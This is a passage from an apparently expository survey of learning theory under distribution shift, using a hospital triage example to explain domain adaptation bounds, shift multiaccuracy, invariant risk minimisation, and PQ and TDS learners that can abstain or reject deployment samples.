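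### Pairwise comparison for a different error

Li, Han and Jun (2026), in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, study another method that compares models in pairs, without any shift. They measure error by the average absolute distance from f*. Their algorithm chooses

f̂ = argmin over f of max over g of (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · sign(g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)).

The average is large when the labels tend to lie on the same side of f as the rival's predictions. Li and colleagues prove that with enough data the error is at most three times that of the best model in the class, and that no learner restricted to the class can guarantee a smaller factor. The result extends to many infinite classes. ERM with squared loss has no such constant-factor guarantee.

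This factor of 3 is not a substitute for the 17, as an example from the paper shows. The true value is 0 on every input. A spiky model predicts 1 on 1% of the inputs and 0 on the rest, while a flat model predicts 0.05 everywhere. Sign betting selects the spiky model because its average absolute error is lower, 0.01 against 0.05. ERM with squared loss selects the flat model, whose mean squared error is 0.0025 against 0.01. If all the inputs in deployment come from that 1%, the spiky model is wrong by 1 on every input, while the flat model is still wrong by 0.05. ERM's choice is therefore the better one here for anyone who expects the inputs to change.

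### Using unlabelled deployment inputs

If a sample of deployment inputs does become available, there is a more practical option. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, fit two functions together, a model f and an auxiliary function b, by minimising the sum of

- the average of (f(x) + b(x) − y)² over labelled training examples;
- λ times the average of b(x)² over unlabelled deployment inputs.

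They then discard b and deploy f. Because b is cheap wherever deployment inputs are rare, it absorbs the errors of f there, and f can concentrate on the inputs that matter. Yamamoto and Wainwright show that, with unlimited data and the best possible b, the method chooses f to minimise

E_Q[ (f(x) − f*(x))² / (1 + λw(x)) ],

where w is the density ratio. The method never has to estimate w.

The divisor lies between 1 and 1 + λC. With λ = 1/C, it is at most 2, so in the limit f has at most twice the deployment error of the best model in the class. In the example with C = 100, f's error is therefore at most 0.005, even if no model is close to the truth at every input. This choice of λ again requires more samples, since the finite-sample bound contains a term proportional to 1/(λn), which becomes C/n.

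Yamamoto and Wainwright tested TILT on models they had deliberately made too simple. One test fitted cubic polynomials to a curve with a high-frequency ripple, using 320 labelled training examples and 320 deployment inputs. Another used a network with 16 hidden units on 4,096 features. In both, importance weighting became less accurate as the shift grew, even with the true density ratio, while TILT remained more accurate. In a third test, small image classifiers were trained on clean pictures and tested on darkened and blurred ones. TILT did about as well as ordinary training under small shifts and better under moderate and large ones.

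Yamamoto and Wainwright chose λ for the network and image tests using labelled deployment data, which a hospital in this position would not have. Their finite-sample theory covers only squared loss, so it does not apply to the image classifiers. They also built the shift into every test, so the results do not show how often amplification does serious damage in practice. Amortila and colleagues had also left that question open.

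## Bounding deployment error from training labels and new inputs

Importance weighting, disagreement-based regression and TILT all assume that P(y|x) stays the same. If the hospital has revised its rules for urgency, or if an unrecorded heart condition has become more common, that assumption is false and the methods' guarantees no longer apply. Another family of bounds does not need this assumption. These bounds use labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs, and they represent the effect of any change in the labels as a single number, which cannot be estimated without deployment labels.

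### The three-term bound

Write P(f ≠ g) for the share of training inputs on which two models disagree, and Q(f ≠ g) for the share of deployment inputs. The bound needs two definitions:

joint error: λ = min over g in H of [ R_P(g) + R_Q(g) ]

discrepancy: disc(f) = max over g in H of [ Q(f ≠ g) − P(f ≠ g) ].

The joint error λ is small if one model in the class does well on both distributions. The discrepancy is small if no model in the class disagrees with f much more often in deployment than in training.

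Let g* be the model that reaches λ. If f is wrong on an input, then either g* is wrong too or the two disagree, which is the triangle inequality for 0-1 loss. Therefore

R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(g*) + Q(f ≠ g*)

≤ R_Q(g*) + P(f ≠ g*) + disc(f)

≤ R_Q(g*) + R_P(g*) + R_P(f) + disc(f)

= R_P(f) + λ + disc(f).

The second line follows from the definition of the discrepancy. The third uses the triangle inequality again, which holds because if two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong.

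Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound with a discrepancy that takes the maximum over all pairs of models, so it covers whichever f the learner picks. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the discrepancy to regression. The version above uses a single f, so it is never larger than the maximum over all pairs.

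After the triage hospital's rules change, the classifier errs on 8% of training patients and 22.5% of deployment patients. Suppose g* gives the same answers as the classifier for group A but different answers for a fifth of group B. The two models then disagree on 4% of training patients and 14% of deployment patients. If no other model shows a larger increase, the discrepancy is 10 percentage points. If g* errs on 8% of patients in training and 12% in deployment, λ is 20%, and the bound on deployment error is 8% + 20% + 10% = 38%.

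The discrepancy depends on the class H. If H contained a rule that disagreed with the classifier on all of group B and none of group A, the discrepancy would be 50 points, the same as the total variation distance. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, note that the distance is always zero for a class containing only "always yes" and "always no". But such a class has a large λ. If the urgent share rises from 20% to 30%, the better of its two models errs on 20% of patients before the shift and 30% after, so λ is 50%. Adding models to the class never raises λ and never lowers the all-pairs discrepancy.

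The bound also counts some errors more than once. If the classifier were itself g*, its deployment error would be 12%, but the bound would still be 38% with the same discrepancy. Mansour and colleagues give an alternative. Let g_P and g_Q be the best models in the class for training and deployment. Then

R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(g_Q) + P(f ≠ g_P) + P(g_P ≠ g_Q) + disc,

where disc is the all-pairs version. If f is the best model for both distributions and disc is again 10 points, this gives 12% + 0 + 0 + 10% = 22%. It can also be the worse bound. For example, g_Q might do badly in training while another model does well there and nearly as well as g_Q in deployment. Then P(g_P ≠ g_Q) is large even though λ is small. In any case, finding g_Q takes deployment labels, so this bound does not avoid the problem.

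### What each kind of data can reveal

We can estimate R_P(f) from labelled training data held back from fitting, and the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs from both distributions. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 fresh inputs from each distribution, the discrepancy of a given model exceeds its estimate by at most 3.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For the all-pairs version, the margin is 4.0 points.

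Computing the estimate is harder than collecting the data. The analyst must find the rival whose disagreements with f are most concentrated among deployment inputs, which amounts to training a domain classifier of a restricted form. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note that finding the best such classifier is intractable for most reasonable classes, so they train one approximately. An approximate search may miss the worst rival and underestimate the discrepancy. Practical accuracy estimates based on "disagreement discrepancy" depend on a similar search.

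With deployment labels, R_P(g) + R_Q(g) for any model g gives an upper estimate of the remaining term, λ. But a hospital with those labels hardly needs the bound, because 200 labelled patients are enough to estimate the classifier's error directly to within about 6 points. The three-term bound is meant for cases without deployment labels, where λ has to come from an assumption.

The earlier example of odd and even points shows why. The 100 training inputs are at 1, 3, …, 199, all with label 0, and the 100 deployment inputs are at 0, 2, …, 198. The models are thresholds, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. ERM predicts 0 everywhere and has no training error. Any two thresholds disagree on an interval, which contains at most one more deployment input than training inputs, so the discrepancy is 0.01.

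If the deployment labels are all 0, then λ is 0 and the model makes no errors. If they are all 1, then raising the cut-off corrects predictions on deployment inputs but makes about as many wrong on training inputs, so λ is 0.99 and the model is wrong on every deployment input. The training labels and both sets of inputs are identical in the two cases, so λ cannot be determined from them alone.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) turned this example into a theorem about all learning algorithms in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. However small the discrepancy is required to be, there are training data and deployment inputs that meet the requirement and on which every algorithm can fail. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling of the deployment inputs makes the algorithm's error at least 50% with probability at least one half. The proof uses two opposite labellings,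 all 0 and all 1. Any model's errors under the two add up to 100%, so on every sample the algorithm's error is at least 50% under one of them. One of the labellings must therefore produce an error of at least 50% on at least half of the samples. This labelling depends on the algorithm but not on the sample, so the result does not require an opponent who reacts to the data.

Covariate shift holds under both labellings, because no input occurs in both distributions. A companion theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are also not enough if the discrepancy is large. The three-term bound shows that a small discrepancy and a small λ are enough together, and covariate shift cannot replace either.

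This doesn't contradict the density-ratio bound, because C is infinite in the example. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* notes that giving the missing inputs a tiny probability in training would make little difference. C would then be finite but enormous, and a realistic sample would still contain none of those inputs. A follow-up paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012), found that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But it also describes settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs.

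### Why shrinking the discrepancy can backfire

The training error and the discrepancy are observable, so an analyst can train a model to make their sum small. Mansour and colleagues propose choosing weights for the training examples that minimise the discrepancy. This is risky because it also changes λ, by an amount the analyst can't observe.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which the weights raise deployment error from 0 to 100%. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their label is 1, except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. Deployment inputs lie between 0.95 and 1, where the label is now 0 instead of 1. The models are thresholds again. Unweighted ERM puts the cut-off at 0.85, which is wrong for 5% of training inputs but right for every deployment input. Weights that match the deployment inputs give zero weight to every training example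 below 0.95. The remaining examples all have label 1, so the learner predicts 1 and is wrong on every deployment input.

| | Training error | Discrepancy | λ | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Weighted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Reweighting lowers the observable part of the bound from 0.90 to zero but raises the actual error from zero to 100%. If the label above 0.95 had stayed at 1, the weighted model would have been perfect and the unweighted one wrong everywhere. Reweighting therefore relies on the assumption that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed where the deployment inputs lie.

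A domain-adversarial neural network is a more flexible version of the same idea. It learns features from which a domain classifier cannot distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, while another part of the network learns to predict the training labels from those features. Zhao and colleagues show how this can fail even when a single model could label all the original inputs correctly. In their example, training inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5, while deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. A model that assigns label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is right for both, so λ is 0.

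Now let the network add 1 to the training inputs and subtract 1 from the deployment inputs. Both sets are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the discrepancy is 0. But the label is 1 in the upper half in training and in the lower half in deployment. Any prediction from the new feature is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so λ rises to 1. A model with no training error is wrong on every deployment input. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) independently gives another small example of such a failure.

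If the features have the same distribution in training and deployment, a change in label frequencies makes some error unavoidable. A classifier that uses those features flags the same share of patients in both settings. Suppose the share of urgent patients rises from 20% to 30%. The flagged share can't match both figures, so the training and deployment errors must add up to at least 10%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers features whose distributions match imperfectly, but in this case it gives only about 0.5%.

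They also looked for the effect in networks that recognise handwritten and photographed digits, using datasets with different digit frequencies. Deployment accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while training accuracy continued to rise. These were small networks from 2019, but the experiment illustrates how hard it is in practice to know when to stop training without deployment labels.

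### Shift multiaccuracy

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) improves another part of the bound without changing the training distribution. The third line of the derivation bounds P(f ≠ g*) by the sum of the errors of f and g*, which introduces the training error R_P(f). Training f differently gives a smaller bound on P(f ≠ g*).

The shift multiaccuracy error of f is

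SMA(f) = max over g in H of [ Q(f ≠ g) − R_P(g) ].

If this quantity is small, then on deployment inputs f disagrees with each model in the class at most slightly more often than that model was wrong in training. The formula contains no deployment labels, so the available data are enough to estimate it. Replacing Q with P gives the ordinary multiaccuracy error, MA(f), a measure from research on algorithmic fairness. Two inequalities relate these measures to deployment error.

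1. **SMA(f) ≤ MA(f) + disc(f).** For any g, the definition of the discrepancy gives Q(f ≠ g) ≤ P(f ≠ g) + disc(f). The definition of MA gives P(f ≠ g) ≤ R_P(g) + MA(f).
2. **R_Q(f) ≤ SMA(f) + λ.** By the triangle inequality, R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(g*) + Q(f ≠ g*). The last term is at most R_P(g*) + SMA(f), and the two errors of g* add up to λ.

Together they give

R_Q(f) ≤ MA(f) + λ + disc(f).

MA(f) replaces R_P(f) in the bound. A model from the class can't have a training error below the best in the class, but a known algorithm can bring MA(f) close to zero using an ordinary agnostic learner as a subroutine. With a best training error of 0.08, a λ of 0.20 and a discrepancy of 0.10, the bound falls from 0.38 to about 0.30 if the new predictor has the same discrepancy as the old one. Stavropoulos also works out how the new benchmark affects the computation and data needed by algorithms that may reject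 a deployment sample.

MA(f) can be near zero even when every model in the class makes mistakes, because f only has to disagree with each model about as often as the labels do. Suppose 30% of patients with a given record are urgent. A randomised predictor that calls such patients urgent 30% of the time meets this condition exactly, so its multiaccuracy error is zero.

Imitating the labels can reduce accuracy, though. Suppose there is no shift, and the best rule is wrong for a random 8% of every kind of patient. The imitator is then wrong for 14.7% of patients. If the class also contains the best rule with its answers reversed, no predictor with zero multiaccuracy error can have a lower error rate than that. The imitator still has the better guarantee, an error rate of at most 16% compared with 24% for the best rule. But a hospital that expects little shift may reasonably prefer ERM for its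 accuracy.

It can also keep its existing model and compute SMA for that model. MA(f) is never more than R_P(f), so the bound SMA(f) + λ is never worse than the three-term bound. In the triage example, the classifier disagrees with g* on 14% of deployment patients, and g* has a training error of 8%, a difference of 6 points. If no other rival gives a larger difference, the classifier's bound is 6% + 20% = 26%, with no retraining. Stavropoulos proves that SMA(f) is the largest amount by which the error of f could exceed λ, over all possible labellings of the deployment inputs, so no smaller number would be safe for all of them.

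None of this makes λ observable. If the hospital has assumed 20% and the true value is 40%, the 26% becomes 46%.

### Learning from several environments

Labels from several hospitals might provide some evidence about λ. If a relation between symptoms and urgency is the same at all of them, it may well hold at a new one. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, is designed to find such relations automatically.

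IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a predictor w, which turns the features into a prediction. Under the definition given in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Φ elicits an invariant predictor if a single w is optimal in every training environment. IRM minimizes training loss over the pairs that satisfy this condition. The condition alone is not enough, because a representation that ignores the input can also satisfy it.

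Suppose half the patients at every hospital are urgent, and a symptom score classifies 80% of patients correctly everywhere. Arrival by ambulance classifies 95% correctly at one training hospital and 85% at another of the same size, but only 30% at a new hospital with a different ambulance service. If the two features' errors are independent, ERM on the pooled training data produces a classifier that follows ambulance arrival whenever the features disagree. This classifier is wrong for 10% of training patients and 70% of those at the new hospital.

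The symptom score satisfies the invariance condition, because the best prediction from it is always a probability of 80%. The ambulance feature doesn't, because the best probability is 95% at one hospital and 85% at the other. IRM would therefore use the score and err on 20% of patients at all three hospitals. Telling the two features apart requires a loss that evaluates probabilities, such as log loss. With 0-1 loss, "follow the ambulance" is the best use of that feature at both training hospitals, so the feature would satisfy the condition too.

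IRM can fail because a relation can be the same in all the training environments by coincidence. For example, suppose two blood measurements, recorded as deviations from normal, average 3 and 1 for urgent patients at the first hospital, and 1 and 3 at the second. For the other patients, the averages have the opposite sign. Neither measurement alone has a stable relation to urgency, but their sum averages 4 for urgent patients at both hospitals. If each measurement varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of the sum is right for 99.8% of patients at both, so IRM selects the sum over the symptom score. At a third hospital, where the averages for urgent patients are −2 and −2, the sign of the sum is wrong for 99.8% of patients.

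Labels from a third training hospital would usually have exposed the coincidence. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) proves a general version of this for linear models. In its setting, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses only unstable features can have a lower training risk than the best invariant one. A hospital group may have five sites and hundreds of recorded variables, so the condition on the number of environments is demanding. For non-linear models, the paper shows that IRM fails unless the training environments nearly cover all the possible ones, and then it has little advantage over ERM.

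Finding the right invariances may not be enough either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that several predictors can be truly invariant, and that the one that performs best in training may do poorly in a new environment.

More recently, researchers have questioned whether useful invariances exist. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) start from reports that ordinary ERM can match or beat methods designed for new environments, and that it does better with all the recorded variables than with only the causal ones. They attribute both findings to hidden confounding. If the unrecorded heart condition is more common at some hospitals than at others, even the symptom score may relate differently to urgency at each. IRM might then reject every useful feature, whereas ERM could use other variables that carry information about the condition.

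The counterexamples rule out a general guarantee for IRM, but they don't show how often it helps in practice. A hospital group with labels from several sites can check this by leaving out one site at a time, training both methods on the rest, and comparing their errors on the site left out. The results are direct evidence about those sites. Applying them to a new hospital requires assuming that it differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other.

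## Algorithms that certify low error or refuse to predict

A hospital that cannot defend such an assumption may prefer an algorithm that can refuse to predict. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation apply to learners that must predict for every deployment patient. A learner that may refuse can guarantee few errors among the predictions it makes, whatever the distribution of the new inputs. This guarantee still requires one rule in the learner's class to be right, or nearly right, in both training and deployment.

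### Refusing some patients or the whole sample

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a model f and a selector s, which accepts an input (s = 1) or abstains on it (s = 0). Write f* for the true rule, and suppose for now that it belongs to the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, a PQ learner must achieve both

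Pr_Q[ f(x) ≠ f*(x) and s(x) = 1 ] ≤ ε

Pr_P[ s(x) = 0 ] ≤ ε.

Rejections are counted under the training distribution P because no fixed limit on rejections under the deployment distribution Q could hold for every Q. If Q consisted entirely of patients unlike any in training, a good selector would have to reject nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the deployment rejection rate is at most the training rejection rate plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which measures the size of the shift.

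Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed TDS learning, in which the learner either outputs a model for everyone or rejects the whole deployment sample. It must satisfy two conditions, again with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its model has R_Q(f) ≤ ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution in deployment as in training, the learner accepts.

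Suppose 10% of the triage hospital's deployment patients come from a maternity ward that the training data never covered, and the other 90% are like the training patients. The total variation distance is then 10%. With ε set to 2%, a PQ learner abstains on at most 12% of deployment patients, who can go to a nurse instead. It predicts wrongly for at most 2% of all deployment patients, or about 2.3% of those who get a prediction.

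A TDS learner may reject the whole sample because the distribution has changed, leaving even the familiar 90% of patients without predictions. If it accepts, at most 2% of all predictions are wrong, but those errors could all fall in the new ward, where they would affect up to a fifth of the patients.

Abstaining on individuals keeps more of the classifier's value, but all the refusals can fall on one group. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where this imbalance would itself do harm, as with software that classifies gender from photographs and has seen mostly light-skinned faces. In such cases, they recommend collecting more varied training data or not using machine learning at all.

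### Rejecting inputs on which good rules disagree

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, builds the selector by looking for rivals to its own model.

1. Fit f to the training data by ERM, and start by accepting every input.
2. Among the accepted inputs, look for a rule g in the class that agrees with f on the training sample but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment sample.
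3. Abstain from now on wherever f and g disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such rule remains.

If the class contains a rule that agrees with f on everyone except maternity patients, for whom it predicts the opposite, Rejectron finds that rule and abstains on the maternity ward. If every rule that fits the training data gives the same answers for maternity patients, Rejectron keeps predicting for them, which is safe because the true rule is one of these. A domain classifier would flag the whole ward in both cases.

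The same reasoning proves the guarantee. The true rule f* agrees with f on the training sample, since both fit it perfectly. So when the search ends, the accepted inputs on which f* and f disagree make up at most a share ε of the deployment sample. These are exactly the accepted inputs that f misclassifies.

Each round removes at least a share ε of the deployment sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. A rival that agrees with f on all n training examples disagrees with it on only a fraction of about d/n of new training patients, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Over all rounds, the selector therefore rejects a fraction of about d/(nε) of these patients, which equals ε when ε = √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove the √(d/n) rate, up to logarithmic factors, and show that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Without shift, the rate is d/n. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, and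 ignoring constants, the rate is 1% with the guarantee against shift and 0.01% without it.

The guarantee is much weaker when no rule in the class is perfect. Suppose the best rule errs on a share η of patients in both training and deployment. A selector that knew the density ratio could abstain wherever the ratio exceeded a limit R. At most 1/R of training patients have a ratio that high, because the ratio averages at most 1 over P. On everyone else, the shift multiplies the rule's errors by at most R. Rejections in training and errors in deployment then add up to at most 1/R + Rη, which is smallest at R = 1/√η, where it equals 2√η. This bound is 20% for η = 1% and 57% for η = 8%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a total below the order of √η.

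*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for a newer PQ learner. If some rule in the class has error λ_P in training and λ_Q in deployment, then the accepted errors of f are at most

λ_Q + R(λ_P + R_P(f)) + ε,

where the analyst chooses R > 1. With R = 10 and all three error rates at 1%, the bound is 21% plus ε.

Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they trained on handwritten lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of Rejectron that builds the selector from inputs alone kept accuracy high and rejected mostly capitals.

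### Certifying a model by its moments

Rejectron needs an exact solver for ERM, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. Klivans and colleagues wanted algorithms that run in reasonable time, so they assumed that the training inputs follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a standard normal, but assumed nothing about the deployment inputs.

Directly testing whether P and Q are equal would take far too much data. Checking that d yes-or-no features are uniformly distributed takes on the order of 2^(d/2) samples, which is about a billion for 60 features. The TDS algorithm instead compares moments, which are the averages of single features and of products of features. This comparison can miss a shift, but it is enough to guarantee low error for certain kinds of rule.

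Suppose a blood measurement x has a standard normal distribution in training, and a patient is urgent when x exceeds 5. Only one training patient in 3.5 million is urgent, so the sample contains no urgent cases, and the learner predicts "not urgent" for everyone. In deployment, any number of patients might exceed 5, but (x/5)² is at least 1 for each of them, so their share is at most E_Q[x²]/25, where Q is the deployment distribution. If the average of x² is still 1, as in training, the model's error is at most 4%. If the average of x⁴ is also 3, as in training, the bound falls to 3/625, or about 0.5%. If 10% of deployment patients came from a ward where everyone measured 6, the average of x² would rise to 4.5, and the algorithm would refuse to predict.

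The general version, for labels of −1 and +1 and a chosen degree k, has four steps.

1. Over the deployment sample, average every product of features up to degree 2k.
2. Reject if any of these averages differs from its known training value by more than a small tolerance.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p of degree k to the training labels by least squares.
4. Accept, and predict the sign of p.

This works for classes in which every rule f* has sandwiching polynomials. These are two polynomials of degree k that satisfy p_down(x) ≤ f*(x) ≤ p_up(x) at every input x, and for which the average of (p_up − p_down)² under P is at most a small number ε′. In the blood example, −1 and −1 + 2(x/5)² sandwich the true rule.

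Since f* lies between the two polynomials everywhere,

(p − f*)² ≤ 2(p − p_down)² + 2(p_up − p_down)².

The right-hand side is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average is nearly the same in deployment as in training when the moments match. In training, the least-squares fit p has a mean squared error no larger than p_down's, which is at most ε′. So (p − p_down)² averages at most 4ε′ in training, and the right-hand side averages at most 8ε′ + 2ε′ = 10ε′. The sign of p is wrong only where p differs from f* by at least 1, so the deployment error is also at most 10ε′, plus small terms for sampling and imperfectly matched moments.

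The sandwich bounds f* between polynomials at every input, including inputs that training never covered. A polynomial p that was close to f* only on average in training would not be enough. Because f* is not itself a polynomial, matching moments do not directly constrain the average of (p − f*)² in deployment.

If no rule is perfect, Klivans and colleagues certify an error of at most 32λ + ε, where λ is the joint error. This bound exceeds 100% when λ is 20%, so it is useless there, and they prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. A later method, which Stavropoulos describes, improves the bound to λ plus the best training error plus ε. With the same λ and a best training error of 8%, that is 28% plus ε. The method first trains a model f, then compares the averages of f(x) times each product of features between the training and test data. When these averages match, the discrepancy of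 f is small, so the method can certify this without the search over rival models that makes the discrepancy hard to compute.

### Running times and sample sizes

The best-studied class is halfspaces, the linear rules that classify an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. The table gives results for d features with normally distributed training inputs. The lower bounds apply to statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages and include most gradient and moment methods.

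| Task | Running time achieved | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary through the origin, error of order λ, plus ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε | |
| Any boundary, realizable | d^O(log 1/ε) | d^Ω̃(log 1/ε) |
| Any boundary, agnostic, error λ + best training error + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Ω̃(log 1/ε) |
| Any boundary, shift multiaccuracy error at most ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Ω(1/ε) |

(O marks an upper limit and Ω a lower one, up to constants, and a tilde also hides logarithmic factors.)

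The realizable algorithm is faster than plain moment matching because it handles two cases separately. If both labels occur in training, it locates the boundary very precisely and checks that few deployment inputs lie near it. If nearly all training labels are the same, it predicts that label and checks moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε), as in the blood example.

Stavropoulos proved the lower bound in the last row in November 2026. With no shift, a learner that meets the shift multiaccuracy standard can be converted into an ordinary agnostic learner, which needs d^Ω(1/ε²) time for halfspaces. The conversion turns an accuracy of ε into one of about √ε, so the 1/ε² in the exponent becomes 1/ε. The upper and lower bounds are still far apart.

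For some classes, TDS learning needs a prohibitive number of examples, however much computing time is available. A rule on d yes-or-no features is monotone if switching a feature on never changes its answer from urgent to not urgent. Klivans and colleagues prove that TDS learning of monotone rules to 10% error, with uniformly distributed training inputs, takes at least 2^(0.04d) training or deployment examples once d is large. At d = 1,000, that formula gives about a trillion. The result holds even when a monotone rule labels everything correctly. They prove the same bound for convex sets under normally distributed inputs. Ordinary agnostic learning of either class needs far fewer examples, with an exponent that grows only like √d.

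Stavropoulos's paper also identifies what determines the sample size in general. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its best rule can match random labels:

Rad_m = E[ max over f in H of | (1/m) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) | ],

where x₁, …, x_m come from P and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. For 1,000 triage rules and 10,000 patients, it is at most 0.04. If Rad_m is at most ε, then m samples times a polynomial in 1/ε are enough to bring the shift multiaccuracy error down to the order of ε. If Rad_m is larger than a constant times ε, every such learner needs at least the order of √m samples. The lower bound requires m to be at least of order 1/ε², and the class to contain a constant rule and the opposite of each of its rules.

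The square root comes from the birthday problem. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) uses the same argument for a related testing task. Suppose we draw a million patients from P and split them at random into two halves. If the class can match random labels, one of its rules gives noticeably different average answers on one half than on P as a whole. Suppose deployment patients come only from that half. A hospital that sees 100 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing anyone twice, and without repeats the sample looks like an ordinary one from P. Repeats become likely only at around 1,000 patients, the square root of a million.

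### Why the two models are equivalent

You can easily turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner by running it and rejecting the whole sample if its selector turns away noticeably more than a share ε of the deployment patients. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026), Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved that a TDS learner can also be turned into a PQ learner, provided the TDS learner works for every training distribution. This holds even though PQ learning looks harder, since the learner has to decide about each patient separately.

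If the TDS learner accepts, its model is good for all of Q, and the selector can accept every patient. A rejection is harder to use because it applies to the whole sample and does not identify any particular patient. But a learner that usually accepts samples of m training patients and often rejects samples of m deployment patients distinguishes the two kinds of sample. If we replace the training patients with deployment patients one at a time, the probability of acceptance falls by some fixed amount over the m replacements, so some replacement must account for at least 1/m of the fall. Holding the other m − 1 patients fixed at that point gives a test that distinguishes, slightly better than chance, which distribution a single patient came from.

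The algorithm then combines many of these weak tests into a branching program, which sorts patients into regions. In each region, one of three things holds:

- The TDS learner accepts when it sees only patients from that region, so its model for the region is safe to use.
- Nearly all the patients come from deployment, so the selector abstains.
- Nearly all the patients come from training, so any prediction will do, because few deployment patients will ever receive it.

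In the maternity example, the ward's patients would fall in a region where the selector abstains, and the remaining patients would get predictions. Standard boosting also combines weak tests, but it would not work here because it reweights the data between rounds, and a model that the TDS learner certified for the reweighted patients could be poor for the real ones. Splitting the patients into separate regions avoids this problem because the total error is the sum of the errors in the regions.

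The conversion takes polynomial time, but the program has on the order of m² levels, which is at least a hundred million for a TDS learner that needs 10,000 patients. The theorem matters mainly because it transfers known hardness results from PQ learning to TDS learning. Ordinary PAC learning of halfspaces takes polynomial time, but TDS learning of halfspaces to an error of ε, with no assumption about the training distribution, is at least as hard as PAC learning the "and" of about 1/ε halfspaces. As of May 2026, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for PAC learning the "and" of even two. The fast algorithms in the table therefore probably depend on their assumption of well-behaved training inputs.

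Klivans and colleagues also show that membership queries avoid this hardness for halfspaces. Before seeing any deployment patients, the learner may make up inputs and request their labels. It draws random inputs, multiplies each by its label of −1 or +1, and averages the results to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It then accepts only inputs that lie clearly on one side of the boundary. If too few training inputs qualify, it applies a linear transformation that moves a share of the remaining ones away from the boundary, and repeats. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and with high probability every accepted prediction is correct for any deployment distribution.

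A hospital could hardly use this method as it stands. With the constants in the proof, ten features would require roughly ten million synthetic patients in each round. Many of them would be medically impossible, such as patients with a negative pulse, and no doctor could judge whether those cases were urgent.

### When the shift is harmless

Completeness guards against rejection only when P and Q are identical, which in practice they never are, so a TDS learner could reject every real deployment sample and still satisfy the definition. In the original triage example, a moment test would reject the sample because the share of patients in group B has changed, even though the training data covered both groups well.

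PQ learners handle this case better. The ratio of deployment density to training density never exceeded 3.5, so a selector that rejects at most 2% of training patients rejects at most 7% of deployment patients.

A tolerant TDS learner must accept any shift up to a stated size. One way to build one is to run a PQ learner and raise the limit on rejections. With ε at 2%, the PQ learner rejects at most 12% of patients whenever the total variation distance is at most 10%. The hospital could therefore accept any sample with up to 12% rejections and use f for everyone. The deployment error would be at most 2% + 12% = 14%, apart from sampling error. Some extra error is unavoidable, because a learner that must accept the maternity ward without knowing how to label its patients can do no better than toss a coin for them, which gives an error of 5% over all patients.

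This construction needs an efficient PQ learner. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners for several classes when the training inputs are normally distributed. For halfspaces with a boundary through the origin, the 2023 algorithm of Klivans and colleagues was already tolerant in another way, since it can accept any deployment distribution from a broad family of single-peaked shapes (the log-concave distributions) if the features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1.

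Tolerance resolves the objection for small shifts and for shifts within such a family, but it does not help much with a large harmless shift. A tolerance of 50 percentage points would cover the change in the triage hospital's mix, but the lowest error this construction could then certify would be about 54%.

### Promising a minimum number of answers

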